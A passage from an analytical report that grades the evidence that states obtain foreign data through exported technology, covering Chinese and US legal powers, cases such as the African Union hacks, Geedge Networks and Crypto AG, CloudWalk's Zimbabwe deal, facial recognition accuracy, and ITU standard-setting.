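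Lawyers disagree about how far the 2017 law reaches. It allows the agencies to work abroad, and Article 7 has no geographical limit. In 2018 Huawei submitted to American regulators an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law gives the state no power to make a company plant backdoors and does not bind its foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could resist in practice, given how little Chinese courts restrain the Communist Party. Clarke's point seems stronger. It also makes the 2017 law less important than many of Huawei's critics suppose, because Chinese companies faced this pressure before the law was passed and would still face it if the law were repealed.

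No order to Huawei or ZTE for a foreign customer's data has become public. The nearest documented case involves Zoom, an American video service. In December 2020 US prosecutors charged a China-based Zoom employee, who dealt with the Chinese security services on the company's behalf, with disrupting meetings held in the United States to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom said its own investigation had found that the employee also gave the Chinese authorities data on fewer than ten users outside China. The case suggests that whether a company has employees within reach of the Chinese police may matter more than where it has its headquarters.

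The US CLOUD Act of 2018, a law about criminal evidence, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and refused to give to US investigators. Congress settled the dispute by requiring communications and cloud companies to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Investigators still need the appropriate legal order, which for the contents of emails is generally a warrant from a judge who has seen evidence of a crime. The act does not require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data.

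The dispute about the CLOUD Act's reach is mainly about what counts as "control" of data. Whether an American parent company controls the data its foreign subsidiary stores depends on how the two have arranged their business. European data protection law also restricts companies from obeying a foreign court order that is not based on a treaty, so a cloud provider may have to break one country's law to comply with another's. The CLOUD Act gives companies an explicit right to object to an order because of such a conflict only if the other country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Otherwise, companies have to rely on general legal principles about respect for foreign law.

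Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, is closer in purpose to the Chinese law. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to approve rules for choosing targets. If it does, the agencies can target foreigners they reasonably believe to be outside the United States without a separate court order for each one. They issue directives requiring American communications companies to assist. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a company may challenge a directive, but the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Yahoo fought directives under an earlier version of the law in 2008 and lost, after the government had asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day.

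Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force remain binding until they expire. The Brennan Center, an American group that wants tighter limits on the surveillance, says the court last approved the rules on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to revive the law through the annual defence bill.

The US government estimates that it had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Officials also say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way. They want the law renewed, so they may have reason to overstate that percentage, but they have little reason to exaggerate how many foreigners they watch. Congress is mainly debating whether agencies should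 need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications, a change that would not benefit foreigners.

Section 702 covers collection with the help of companies in the United States, and its reach abroad is also disputed. Lawyers disagree about whether a directive can extend to data that an American company keeps only on foreign servers. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States, partly because it found that Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection. The EU accepted a replacement in 2023, after the US government promised new limits on surveillance and a way for Europeans to complain.

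The American powers have more legal safeguards than the Chinese ones. The public also knows far more about them, so there is better evidence that the United States uses its companies to obtain foreigners' data. Section 702 belongs in the middle grade because its use is documented, with official statistics, whereas China's intelligence law on its own is evidence only of a capability. An American order would also usually reach more data, because American companies run the clouds they build abroad, whereas Huawei often hands its systems over to a local operator. A later section covers what US jurisdiction over these clouds means for control.

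### The African Union's headquarters

China paid for the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied most of the computer systems. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that these systems had been sending the organisation's data to China for five years.

According to *Le Monde*, a computer scientist at the African Union noticed in January 2017 that its servers were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were almost empty. The servers were sending large amounts of data to Shanghai, and had apparently done so every night since January 2012. The organisation bought new servers, turned down a Chinese offer to configure them and strengthened its encryption. A search of the building also found microphones in desks and walls, though *Le Monde* did not say whose they were.

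*Le Monde* relied on anonymous sources inside the African Union. China's ambassador to the organisation called the story "ridiculous and preposterous". Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the African Union Commission, also rejected it at a press appearance in Beijing alongside China's foreign minister. According to Reuters, he argued that the organisation had no secret defence files worth stealing. Both sides had an interest in avoiding a quarrel. The *Financial Times* soon obtained its own confirmation of the hack, and in 2020 a former African Union official told Reuters that *Le Monde*'s account was accurate.

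The theft therefore probably happened, but nobody has published the server records, the addresses in Shanghai or any malicious software. Outsiders cannot check the account, so it falls just short of the middle grade.

The evidence of Huawei's involvement is weaker. *Le Monde* wrote of backdoors but did not describe any, and New America found no public evidence of them. Huawei told the BBC that the data centre facilities it supplied had no storage or data transfer functions. However, its own website had described putting all of the African Union's computing and storage into a central data centre. This makes Huawei's denial less credible, but it doesn't show how the data got out. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that the Chinese military could have planted its own tools without Huawei's knowledge. *Le Monde* also cited leaked documents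 showing that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had spied on the African Union's communications in 2009 and 2010, although Britain had not built the headquarters, which opened two years later.

The second theft is much better documented. On 17 January 2020 Japan's Computer Emergency Response Team warned the African Union of suspicious traffic between its network and an internet domain associated with the hacking group Bronze President. The African Union's technicians traced the traffic to servers in a basement and found that someone was copying video from security cameras in offices, corridors, meeting rooms and parking areas. The hackers hid the video in normal outgoing traffic during business hours and paused at lunchtime. Reuters obtained a five-page internal memo describing these events. The Japanese official who sent the warning confirmed it on the record. The security company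 Secureworks confirmed the link between the domain and the group, and had strong evidence that the group was operating from China.

That puts the 2020 theft in the middle grade, though the evidence that the hackers were in China is stronger than the evidence that they worked for the state. China denied involvement. Chan notes in *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* that one analyst suggested the footage might help to train Chinese AI, but the analyst was guessing at the motive.

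Neither case shows that the hackers needed the vendor's help, and a group that can break into foreign ministries elsewhere could presumably break into this organisation without it. In 2020 the servers were in an older complex across the road from the new conference centre that China had built. Chinese technicians helped maintain the organisation's systems, so they may have had access, but the memo as reported does not implicate them.

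The vendor's role mattered more afterwards. The former official told Reuters that the African Union was unlikely to protest because it relied on China to keep its systems running. When a power failure knocked out part of the network that June, Chinese technicians quickly repaired it. "Attacking the Chinese, for us, it's a very bad idea," the official said. This is one person's opinion, but it describes a plausible form of influence, in which a victim that depends on a supplier is less willing to complain.

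### Papua New Guinea's data centre

In Papua New Guinea, investigators examined the equipment itself. The state telecom company, Telikom, signed a contract with Huawei in September 2010 for a government network and data centre, and China Exim Bank lent about $53 million for it that December, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 359 million government concessional loan*. Huawei finished the project in July 2014, but the data centre in Port Moresby did not start operating until 2018.

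By then the government had set aside too little money to run it, software licences had expired, and nobody had replaced the worn-out batteries. The government asked Australia for help, which led to a 65-page security review. The NZ Herald reported that the government's own National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the review, but a contractor hired by Australia's foreign ministry wrote it. Australia was trying to keep Huawei out of Pacific networks at the time, which is a reason to be careful with the contractor's view of Huawei's motives, but less of a reason to doubt the description of the wiring.

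The review found that the layout did not match the agreed design. The core switches, which direct traffic around the centre, were not behind the firewalls, so an intruder could connect remotely without setting off an alarm. The encryption used an algorithm that experts had considered "openly broken" for two years before Huawei installed it. Support for the firewalls had ended in 2016. The contractor concluded with high confidence that outsiders could easily intercept data, and suggested that Huawei had made the centre insecure on purpose.

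The firewalls still had two years of support left when Huawei completed the project, so their age was partly the result of the government's delay. The delay does not explain the broken algorithm or the misplaced switches, but bad workmanship would look much the same as sabotage. In 2019 British government evaluators found many flaws in Huawei's code during routine inspections, and New America notes that no public evidence shows anyone planted them as backdoors.

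The review's published findings show that someone could have intercepted the data, which is the lowest grade of evidence, but they include no example of anyone doing so. They don't support the description in RNZ's *Chinese-built data centre in PNG exposed weakness* (2020), which calls the review a catalogue of Beijing's efforts to spy on Papua New Guinea. There was also little data to steal, because only a handful of departments had moved in, according to Data Center Dynamics.

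The case also shows that local operation can be a weak protection. Papua New Guinea's government owned the centre but could not afford to maintain it, and an outdated system with expired licences is an easy target for any country's hackers. The government called it a "failed investment". In March 2026 Telikom, the company that had signed the original contract with Huawei, opened a new data centre. *PNG launches sovereign AI data centre to boost digital independence* (Vela, 2026) reports that Telikom's chief executive said at the launch that the country's data had been stored offshore for many years. This suggests that the Huawei centre had never served its purpose.

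### The police system in Lahore

The accusation about Lahore, Pakistan, is more specific and comes from a company that worked on the project. In 2016 Huawei hired Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small Californian software firm, to help with its $150 million bid for the city's police system. The two companies fell out, and in August 2021 BES sued Huawei in a federal court in California, accusing it of stealing trade secrets.

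One of BES's products combined sensitive records from different Pakistani agencies so that the police could search them together. BES alleged that Huawei told it to install a copy in a Huawei laboratory in China, with full access to the data from Lahore. According to Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan*, BES said it agreed because Huawei threatened to end the contract and withhold payment, and because Huawei said the Pakistani authorities had approved. BES called the result a backdoor, but if the authorities had approved, it would be closer to data sharing by consent.

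Huawei said there was no evidence that it had ever put a backdoor in its products. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei acknowledged installing a copy of the system in China but described it as a test version, physically isolated from the live network in Lahore. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the copy was connected to that network. A senior official at the police authority told the newspaper that the authority was looking into the claims and had so far found no evidence that Huawei had stolen data.

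No court is known to have upheld BES's allegation. Huawei had started arbitration against BES in Islamabad in September 2018, and Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* reports that it was still going on when Huawei responded to the California suit. BES wanted money from Huawei and so had a strong reason to exaggerate, but it seems unlikely to have invented the whole account, in which BES itself helped set up the access. The case belongs in the lowest grade because, although the copy in China gave Huawei a possible route to the data, the only evidence that the route was used is BES's own claim in a lawsuit.

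Records of who connected to the system would have done much to settle the question. In 2019 the BBC reported that staff at the Lahore police authority had found Wi-Fi cards in the cabinets of Huawei's street cameras and had told the company to remove them. Huawei said the cards were there to help engineers diagnose faults, and that it had mentioned them in its bid. That may be true, but a card installed for repairs also provides a way into the system, and auditing the equipment allowed the authority to decide whether it wanted one.

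### Geedge Networks

In September 2025 activists published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship systems, and from MESA, a research lab at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. Its clients include Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Because the files are the company's own records and anyone can download them, they are better evidence about a Chinese vendor's access than any of the previous cases.

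Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that phone and internet companies install in their networks so that traffic passes through it. The device uses deep packet inspection, which examines each small unit of traffic to work out which website or app a person is using and, if the traffic is not encrypted, to read its content. Encryption conceals the content of most modern websites and messages, but not who connected to what, when and from where. Other Geedge software lets security agencies search this information. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) cites the files as evidence of a design that combines a citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile.

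The host governments decide what to block. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a program that lets local staff allow or ban individual virtual private networks (VPNs), which are a common way around censorship because they hide which sites a person visits. But Geedge maintains and updates the underlying system remotely from China.

Vendor staff also seem to have handled client countries' data. InterSecLab, a digital forensics group, spent months examining the files. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports InterSecLab's finding that the system relied on employees in China to manage it remotely, and that Geedge shared data on its clients' internet users with students at the MESA laboratory. Geedge and China's foreign ministry did not respond to questions from *The Globe and Mail*,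 one of InterSecLab's publishing partners.

The company and the laboratory had close enough ties to make such sharing easy. Geedge's chief technology officer came from MESA, and Wu points out in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that many of the laboratory's teachers and students appear in the records of who wrote the company's code.

Geedge also kept a shared database, drawn from all its installations, of the servers that people use to get round censorship. If engineers identified such a server in Pakistan, for instance, Myanmar could block it almost immediately. This is a documented case of an exporter using information from client countries to improve its product, though the information concerns servers more than individuals.

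China's own censorship may have benefited as well. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove and colleagues, 2026) compared Geedge's code with the behaviour of the Great Firewall. It found that the Chinese government uses the Tiangou gateway as one of the firewall's three known filtering systems, as Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*. An improvement made with foreign traffic could therefore reach the domestic system. But a shared product does not prove that any particular improvement came from abroad, and nobody has measured one.

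Geedge belongs in the middle grade for both access by the vendor and sharing with researchers. It is the clearest Chinese case in which the vendor's role was necessary, because the data reached China through the company's own maintenance and research arrangements. But it is not evidence of espionage by the Chinese state. Tong and Cai found no explicit state directives in the leak. A state laboratory received the data, but that is different from an intelligence agency asking for it, although the difference may be small in practice.

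### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of a state spying through exported equipment is that of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, using a foundation in Liechtenstein to hide their ownership. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in February 2020, drawing on the CIA's classified history of the operation and recollections that German intelligence officials had compiled.

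The NSA and its German counterparts helped design some of the encryption in Crypto AG's machines so that it looked sound but was much easier to break than customers believed. When an embassy sent an encrypted message, American listening stations intercepted it along with many others, and the NSA could decode it in far less time than it would have needed with a properly designed machine. The operation differed from the alleged transfers at the African Union because Crypto AG's machines sent nothing back to the manufacturer.

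A Crypto AG customer who checked the outgoing traffic would have found nothing wrong, because the messages went only to their intended recipients. Running the machines with local staff would not have helped. The only real protection was to test the mathematics of the encryption, and few governments had anyone who could. Most of the company's own employees did not know about the arrangement.

Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. In the 1980s its machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States passed information from Argentina's communications to Britain. Germany left the partnership in 1993, but the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that Switzerland's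 intelligence service had known about the American role since 1993.

This evidence is as strong as the middle grade allows, since it comes from the spies' own records and an official inquiry. It is also close to the highest grade, because the intelligence reached people who were making decisions in a war. Counting it as a measured effect would require an estimate of what Britain would have done without the decoded messages, which the published accounts do not include. The vendor was necessary in this case, because only the manufacturer could weaken the machines before they were sold. The African Union cases leave open whether the vendor was necessary.

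Switzerland's neutrality helped attract customers, but the vendor's nationality was a poor guide to who could read their messages. The secret also lasted a long time. Iran was suspicious enough by 1992 to arrest one of the company's salesmen, and *The Baltimore Sun* published much of the story in 1995, yet some governments kept buying the machines. The absence of public proof against Huawei is therefore less reassuring than it might seem. The same is true of every foreign vendor, so this is more a reason for a host government to inspect whatever it buys than to prefer one country's equipment.

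## Whether data gathered abroad improves the exporter's AI

Geedge pooled information from its client countries to improve the service it sold to all of them. Many writers assume that Chinese facial recognition companies do the same on a much larger scale, by training their software on foreign faces. The best statistical evidence that a company can turn government data into new products comes from inside China. The evidence is much weaker for the foreign case that nearly everyone cites, CloudWalk's 2018 agreement with Zimbabwe.

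### One dataset, two products

A company can reuse data across products, but it can't reuse the hours an engineer spends on one of them. For example, it can train a police system on a collection of faces and then use the same faces in software that tracks customers around a store.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, built a model around this idea. (The three economists also worked on the study of the surveillance trade discussed earlier.) Their model describes a firm that has won a government contract and makes software for both the government and commercial customers. In slightly simplified notation:

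commercial software = F(G, P, S, N₁; X, C)

government software = H(G, P, S, N₂; X, C)

F and H are production functions, which give the amount of software the firm can make from the following inputs.

- G is the government data that the contract provides, such as video from street cameras.
- P is private data that the firm has from other sources.
- S covers other inputs that both products can use, such as tools for managing large datasets.
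- N₁ and N₂ are inputs that only one product can use at a time, mainly staff and equipment.
- X stands for the firm's own characteristics, and C for everything else about the contract, including its value and any political connections it brings.

G is the same in both equations, whereas the firm has to divide its staff between N₁ and N₂. If two identical firms win contracts that differ only in how much data they provide, the difference in commercial output per unit of extra data is:

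change in commercial software / ΔG = ∂F/∂G + (∂F/∂P)(ΔP/ΔG) + (∂F/∂S)(ΔS/ΔG) + (∂F/∂N₁)(ΔN₁/ΔG)

The term ∂F/∂G is the direct effect of government data. Training on more faces improves the algorithm, and therefore the commercial product. The other terms are indirect effects, each of which multiplies the change in another input by that input's usefulness. A firm with plenty of police video may collect less private data, which reduces the benefit. It may also get better at handling large datasets, which increases the benefit. The police contract may take engineers away from commercial work. If that loss is large enough, the firm will make less commercial software than before, so the model alone doesn't determine whether government data helps.

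The firm doesn't necessarily need to keep the images. A contract might require them to stay on police servers, but the firm gets much the same commercial benefit if it can keep the algorithm it trained on them. Beraja and colleagues treat keeping the images and keeping the algorithm as equivalent.

### What Chinese police contracts did for the firms that won them

To measure the effect, Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 police and other public security contracts involving at least one of these firms. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

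The economists couldn't see what data each firm received, so they used the number of cameras as a stand-in. They counted the high-resolution cameras that government bodies in each prefecture had already bought and divided by the population. They used cameras per person because software learns more from seeing the same face several times. They called a contract "data-rich" if the local police had more cameras per person than the median when awarding it, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

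To measure output, the researchers counted the new software and major upgrades that each firm had registered with the Chinese government. They labelled 13,000 of these products by hand, then used a machine learning program to sort the products by intended customer.

The method is called triple differences. In simplified form, it first compares a firm's cumulative software releases before and after the firm wins its first public security contract. Some of the increase would have happened anyway because the whole industry was growing, so the method then subtracts the growth common to all firms in that period. The remaining increase may reflect the data, but it may also reflect the money and prestige that come with any police contract. The last step is therefore to compare the remaining increase for firms with data-rich contracts with that for firms with data-scarce ones. Both groups won police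 contracts, so the general benefits of winning one should largely cancel out.

The regression does all this at once:

cumulative releases = bₜ + aₜ × data-rich + firm effect + period effect + error

Here t is the number of half-years since the contract, and "data-rich" is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the period effect accounts for changes that affect all of them. The coefficient bₜ is the increase after a data-scarce contract, and aₜ is the additional increase after a data-rich one.

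| Time since first contract | Commercial products, data-scarce contract | Extra commercial products if data-rich (standard error) | Extra government products if data-rich (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 (0.4) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.6) |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 (0.6) | 2.9 (0.6) |

After three years, a firm with a data-scarce contract had released about 5.8 more commercial products, and a firm with a data-rich contract about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is about 20 percent of what firms had produced before the contract. Its 95 percent range is roughly 0.8 to 2.9, so the effect is probably real but could be fairly small. Much of the effect appeared in the third year. The firms also produced more government software, so their commercial products did not come at the expense of their police work.

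The firms that won data-rich contracts tended to be older and had released an average of 27 products before their first contract, compared with 21 for the other group. The most obvious objection is therefore that better firms win these contracts. But the firm effect accounts for a lasting advantage, and the two groups' output trends did not differ significantly before the contracts. Controlling for the firms' age, capital, outside funding and earlier output made little difference.

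The effect of data-rich contracts persisted when Beraja and colleagues tested whether those contracts were also more valuable in other ways. They controlled for the contracts' monetary value, the tasks specified in them and the wealth of the area. To test whether such a contract improved a firm's reputation, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, since customers would learn little from a second contract. To test for political connections, they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts from firms' home provinces.

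They also tried to separate the direct effect from the indirect ones. After a data-rich contract, firms released more software for storing and transmitting data, which suggests they had learned to manage it better. If this learning explained the whole result, firms already making such software should have been best placed to benefit. Allowing for firms' earlier software barely changed the estimate. This supports a direct effect, although a firm's earlier software is only a rough guide to what it learned later.

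The study's main weakness is that it uses camera density as a proxy for access to data. Some firms in heavily watched prefectures may have received little video that they could reuse. If such errors were random, they would probably make the estimate too low, but camera density may also be correlated with some local advantage that the economists didn't measure. The outcome is also a count of products, which doesn't show whether facial recognition became more accurate. The study did find an increase in video recognition software, which needs a great deal of data, so the extra products were not all trivial.

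Even with these reservations, this is a measured effect, the highest of the three grades of evidence. But all the contracts were Chinese.

### What must also be true abroad

The result carries over to a foreign contract only if the contract gives the vendor data that it may use for its own products. Access for repairs isn't enough, even if an engineer could copy the files. *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain* (Prasso, 2019) reports that Huawei's spokesman in Zambia said the company only supplied the technology and the Zambians operated it. The manager of Zambia's national data centre, which Huawei built, compared it to a new house where the owner changes the locks. The comparison may be optimistic, given reports of Huawei employees working inside a Zambian data centre, but a host that does run its own system can keep the vendor from reusing the data.

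The data must also leave the host country, or the vendor must train a model there and take the model home. Data localisation laws, which require certain records to stay in the country, may not prevent the vendor from taking the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a law that covers only the original photographs could still allow its export.

Finally, the data has to add something the firm lacks. A Chinese company rarely needs foreign faces just to have more of them. The Heilongjiang system alone had room for about twice as many images as Zimbabwe has people. Foreign data is more likely to help by adding variety, such as types of faces that are rare in the company's existing collection. Its value also depends on the product. Faces help to train facial recognition, and a later section considers whether exports produce anything useful for general-purpose AI models.

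Chinese police contracts meet the first two conditions much more easily. The firm usually has to handle the data to do its job, and the data doesn't have to cross a border to reach the firm's engineers.

### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

CloudWalk is a facial recognition company in Guangzhou, in southern China. Zimbabwean officials attended a signing ceremony at its headquarters on 26 March 2018, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Academy of Science CloudWalk to Export AI Technology to Zimbabwe*. Several later accounts date the agreement to April, when President Emmerson Mnangagwa made a state visit to China.

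The two sides signed a "strategic cooperation framework agreement". Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* reports that the agreement covered financial services and security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, and that CloudWalk would help set up a national database of faces. Framework agreements often leave prices and detailed obligations to later contracts. Zimbabwe's government told its citizens little about this one. Kubatana's *Facial recognition technology partnership with China risks compromising privacy rights* (2018) says the details of that spring's agreements with China were sketchy, and credits the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* with revealing the contents of this one.

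The story about sending faces to China also comes largely from the *Global Times*, which interviewed Yao Zhiqiang, a director at CloudWalk's research centre. In the January 2026 essay *Capturing the Face*, Zheng calls this interview the key source for the transfer and notes that it has since disappeared from the newspaper's website and is now available only in an internet archive.

The newspaper's report is the source most often behind the claim that CloudWalk received facial data from Zimbabwe, but it is evidence that the transfer had not yet happened in the spring of 2018. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* summarised the report in May 2018. At that point CloudWalk was still training its software on data it had collected itself and waiting for a database from the Zimbabwean government. Zimbabwe still had to build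 much of the camera network, and the coming election had affected the project.

Others soon reported the plan as if it were already under way. Dzoma did so in the headline *Zimbabwe Government Is Sending Our Faces To China*. Foreign Policy's *Beijing’s Big Brother Tech Needs African Faces*, from July 2018, first says that the deal was on hold until the election and that Zimbabwe *would* send data on millions of people, but later says that CloudWalk already had access to the data.

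After that, the deal seems to have stalled. Shingi Magada, a Zimbabwean consultant who had helped arrange it, told Prasso that the government asked for a discount once it learned that CloudWalk would send facial data to China to perfect its technology. "We were just giving away our data," he said. Hikvision then made a competing offer. Magada was close to the negotiations and had no obvious reason to invent a problem with the deal. Baker's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* gives the same account but takes it from Prasso, so it isn't independent confirmation.

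Hikvision had already signed a memorandum with Zimbabwe in June 2018 and donated facial recognition technology for border posts and airports, as Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control* reports. The government therefore had another supplier to turn to when it asked CloudWalk for better terms.

*Chinese tech revolution comes to Zim* (Masau, 2019), an October article in Zimbabwe's state-run *Herald*, complicates this account. Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former ambassador to China, told Masau that CloudWalk had donated facial recognition terminals and that workers were installing them at every border post. CloudWalk may have supplied equipment without receiving the database. Or someone may have confused CloudWalk with Hikvision, since Mutsvangwa had signed the memorandum with Hikvision about border posts 16 months earlier. In either case,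 the presence of a terminal at a border post does not show that its pictures went to Guangzhou.

The strongest official statement about the terms came in December 2021, when the US government restricted American investment in CloudWalk. The US Treasury said in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* that the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from its surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China, so that the company could improve its recognition of people with different skin tones. It did not say that Zimbabwe had sent any images. The US government was making a case against CloudWalk, but its description fits what Yao and Magada had said.

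Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* (June 2022) contradicts its own headline in its first sentence, which says that CloudWalk is "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reported that CloudWalk was already harvesting voters' data for storage and processing in China.

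But CloudWalk did not build the voter registration system. According to Baker, Laxton, a company based in China, won the contract for the registration kits, and Ipsidy, an American firm, supplied the technology for removing duplicate voters. The government could still have given CloudWalk a copy of the register, but the 2022 article doesn't explain when or how it did so. The accounts also differ on which images were involved, variously mentioning a national database, the voter register and the surveillance network.

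The agreement probably did promise CloudWalk data, because people on both sides of the deal and the US government have said so. Zimbabwean law would not have prevented the transfer in 2018. Kuda Hove of the Media Institute of Southern Africa, a press freedom group, told Foreign Policy that the country had no law or regulator to protect people's data. But the case falls in the lowest grade of evidence because there is no public record of a transfer with a date, a number of images or a named official who approved it.

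It is also unclear whether CloudWalk trained a model on Zimbabwean faces, in either country, and whether its software improved as a result. Zheng finds that the company has said little about what happened to the data or how it trained the software. The evidence therefore does not establish Chilukuri and Scanlon's claim that the deal strengthened CloudWalk's algorithms.

### What a million more faces might be worth

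If Zimbabwe did send the faces, could they have made much difference? A made-up example shows how the answer depends on what the company already has. In machine learning, error often falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data. Suppose that the share of comparisons a system gets wrong for some group of people is:

error = n^(−0.3)

where n is the number of training images from that group. With this exponent, ten times as many images cut the error by about half. The exponent is illustrative and does not come from CloudWalk or any other company.

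Suppose a company has 100 million images of one group and 100,000 of another. It adds a million images of each, and then a million more.

| Illustrative errors per 100,000 comparisons | Well-represented group | Poorly represented group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 398 | 3,162 |
| After 1 million more images | 397 | 1,540 |
| After another 1 million | 396 | 1,269 |

The first extra million prevents about one error per 100,000 comparisons in the well-represented group and more than 1,600 in the poorly represented group. The second million helps much less, even for the poorly represented group. A small country's data can therefore be very valuable to a company that has almost nothing like it, but additional data becomes less valuable as the company gets more.

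CloudWalk was also collecting its own data, which could make the gain in this example smaller. If the company had already gathered a million images of the poorly represented group, its error rate for that group would start at about 1,585 per 100,000. Another million images would lower the rate to about 1,287, an improvement less than a fifth as large as the one in the table. CloudWalk has not said how many African faces it had collected, so nobody outside the company can tell which starting point is closer to the truth.

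Zimbabwe was not the only possible source of faces, because a company can also obtain photographs without signing an agreement with a government. Transsion, a Chinese phone maker, had more than 30 percent of the African smartphone market by 2018. Zheng cites a report that the company had analysed several million photographs of dark-skinned Africans to improve its cameras, though how it collected them remains unclear. It has also worked with the University of Leeds to measure the skin of people with a range of skin tones. However, improving selfies is a different task from identifying suspects, and Transsion's photographs may not have been available to CloudWalk.

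The formula treats the groups as completely separate, but software that learns from one group usually improves somewhat on others too, so the gap between them would be smaller in practice. It also treats every image as equally useful. A register with one photograph of each adult may be worth less than a smaller set showing each person from many angles, because the software has to learn which features stay the same when the light or pose changes. Street cameras provide that variety, but Zimbabwe was still building its camera network in 2018.

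CloudWalk's method may also rely less on skin colour than methods that use ordinary photographs, because it shines a pattern of light onto the face and measures depth and contours. Zheng thinks it probably still works better if the company trains it on dark-skinned faces.

### What accuracy tests show

Much of the reporting on Zimbabwe cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of software that guesses people's gender from photographs. The study found error rates of less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men and up to 35 percent for darker-skinned women. Foreign Policy used it to argue that African faces were a major opportunity for CloudWalk, but the study didn't test how well software recognises who people are.

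The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition itself by measuring two kinds of error. A false match occurs when the software matches pictures of two different people, which could lead the police to stop someone innocent. A missed match occurs when the software fails to match two pictures of the same person.

NIST's main report on demographic differences, from December 2019, covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. False matches were generally most common for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. False-match rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the table above, the poorly represented group starts with about eight times as many errors as the other. That gap is larger than most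 of those NIST found for missed matches and smaller than many it found for false matches, so no single curve describes both.

NIST has continued to test new algorithms since then. Overall accuracy has improved greatly, but false matches still vary more between groups than missed matches do. More varied training data would therefore help most if it reduced false matches.

There is some evidence that data gathered abroad can improve the exporter's AI. In NIST's tests, several face recognition algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates of false matches for East Asian faces, while most other algorithms did badly on them. This is probably because Chinese companies train on large numbers of East Asian faces, but NIST could not confirm it because it did not examine the training data. By the same reasoning, a company that had millions of African faces to train on would probably do better at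 recognizing Africans.

NIST's records could help test the claim about Zimbabwe, because CloudWalk has submitted algorithms for evaluation. Researchers could check whether its false matches for African faces fell faster after 2018 than those of comparable companies with no such agreement, and whether its results for other groups improved at the same rate. An improvement specific to African faces would be the first real sign of an effect, but it wouldn't prove that the faces came from Zimbabwe, since CloudWalk was collecting its own.

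## Technical standards: committee votes and equipment already installed

Technical standards may let a vendor influence what a host country buys next, even if the vendor never sees the country's data. Formal standards need a committee's approval, but a standard can also become established de facto once enough installed equipment uses it.

### From a proposal to a national rule

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states and about 800 other members, including companies, universities and research institutes. It has more than 4,000 standards in force. *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation* (Klotz, 2023) explains the process for making them, which in simplified form has four steps.

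1. Members propose a "Question", which is a topic for study, to one of the ITU's study groups. Each group covers a field such as security or future networks, and it has to agree to take the Question on.
2. Members send in written proposals, called contributions. A contribution may be a complete draft standard or a change to an existing one.
3. The study group sends the finished draft for approval. Most technical standards take a fast route, on which members have a few weeks to comment. Standards with consequences for policy or regulation take a slower route that includes a formal consultation of governments.
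4. The ITU publishes the standard. Nobody has to follow it unless a government writes it into national law, as governments often do.

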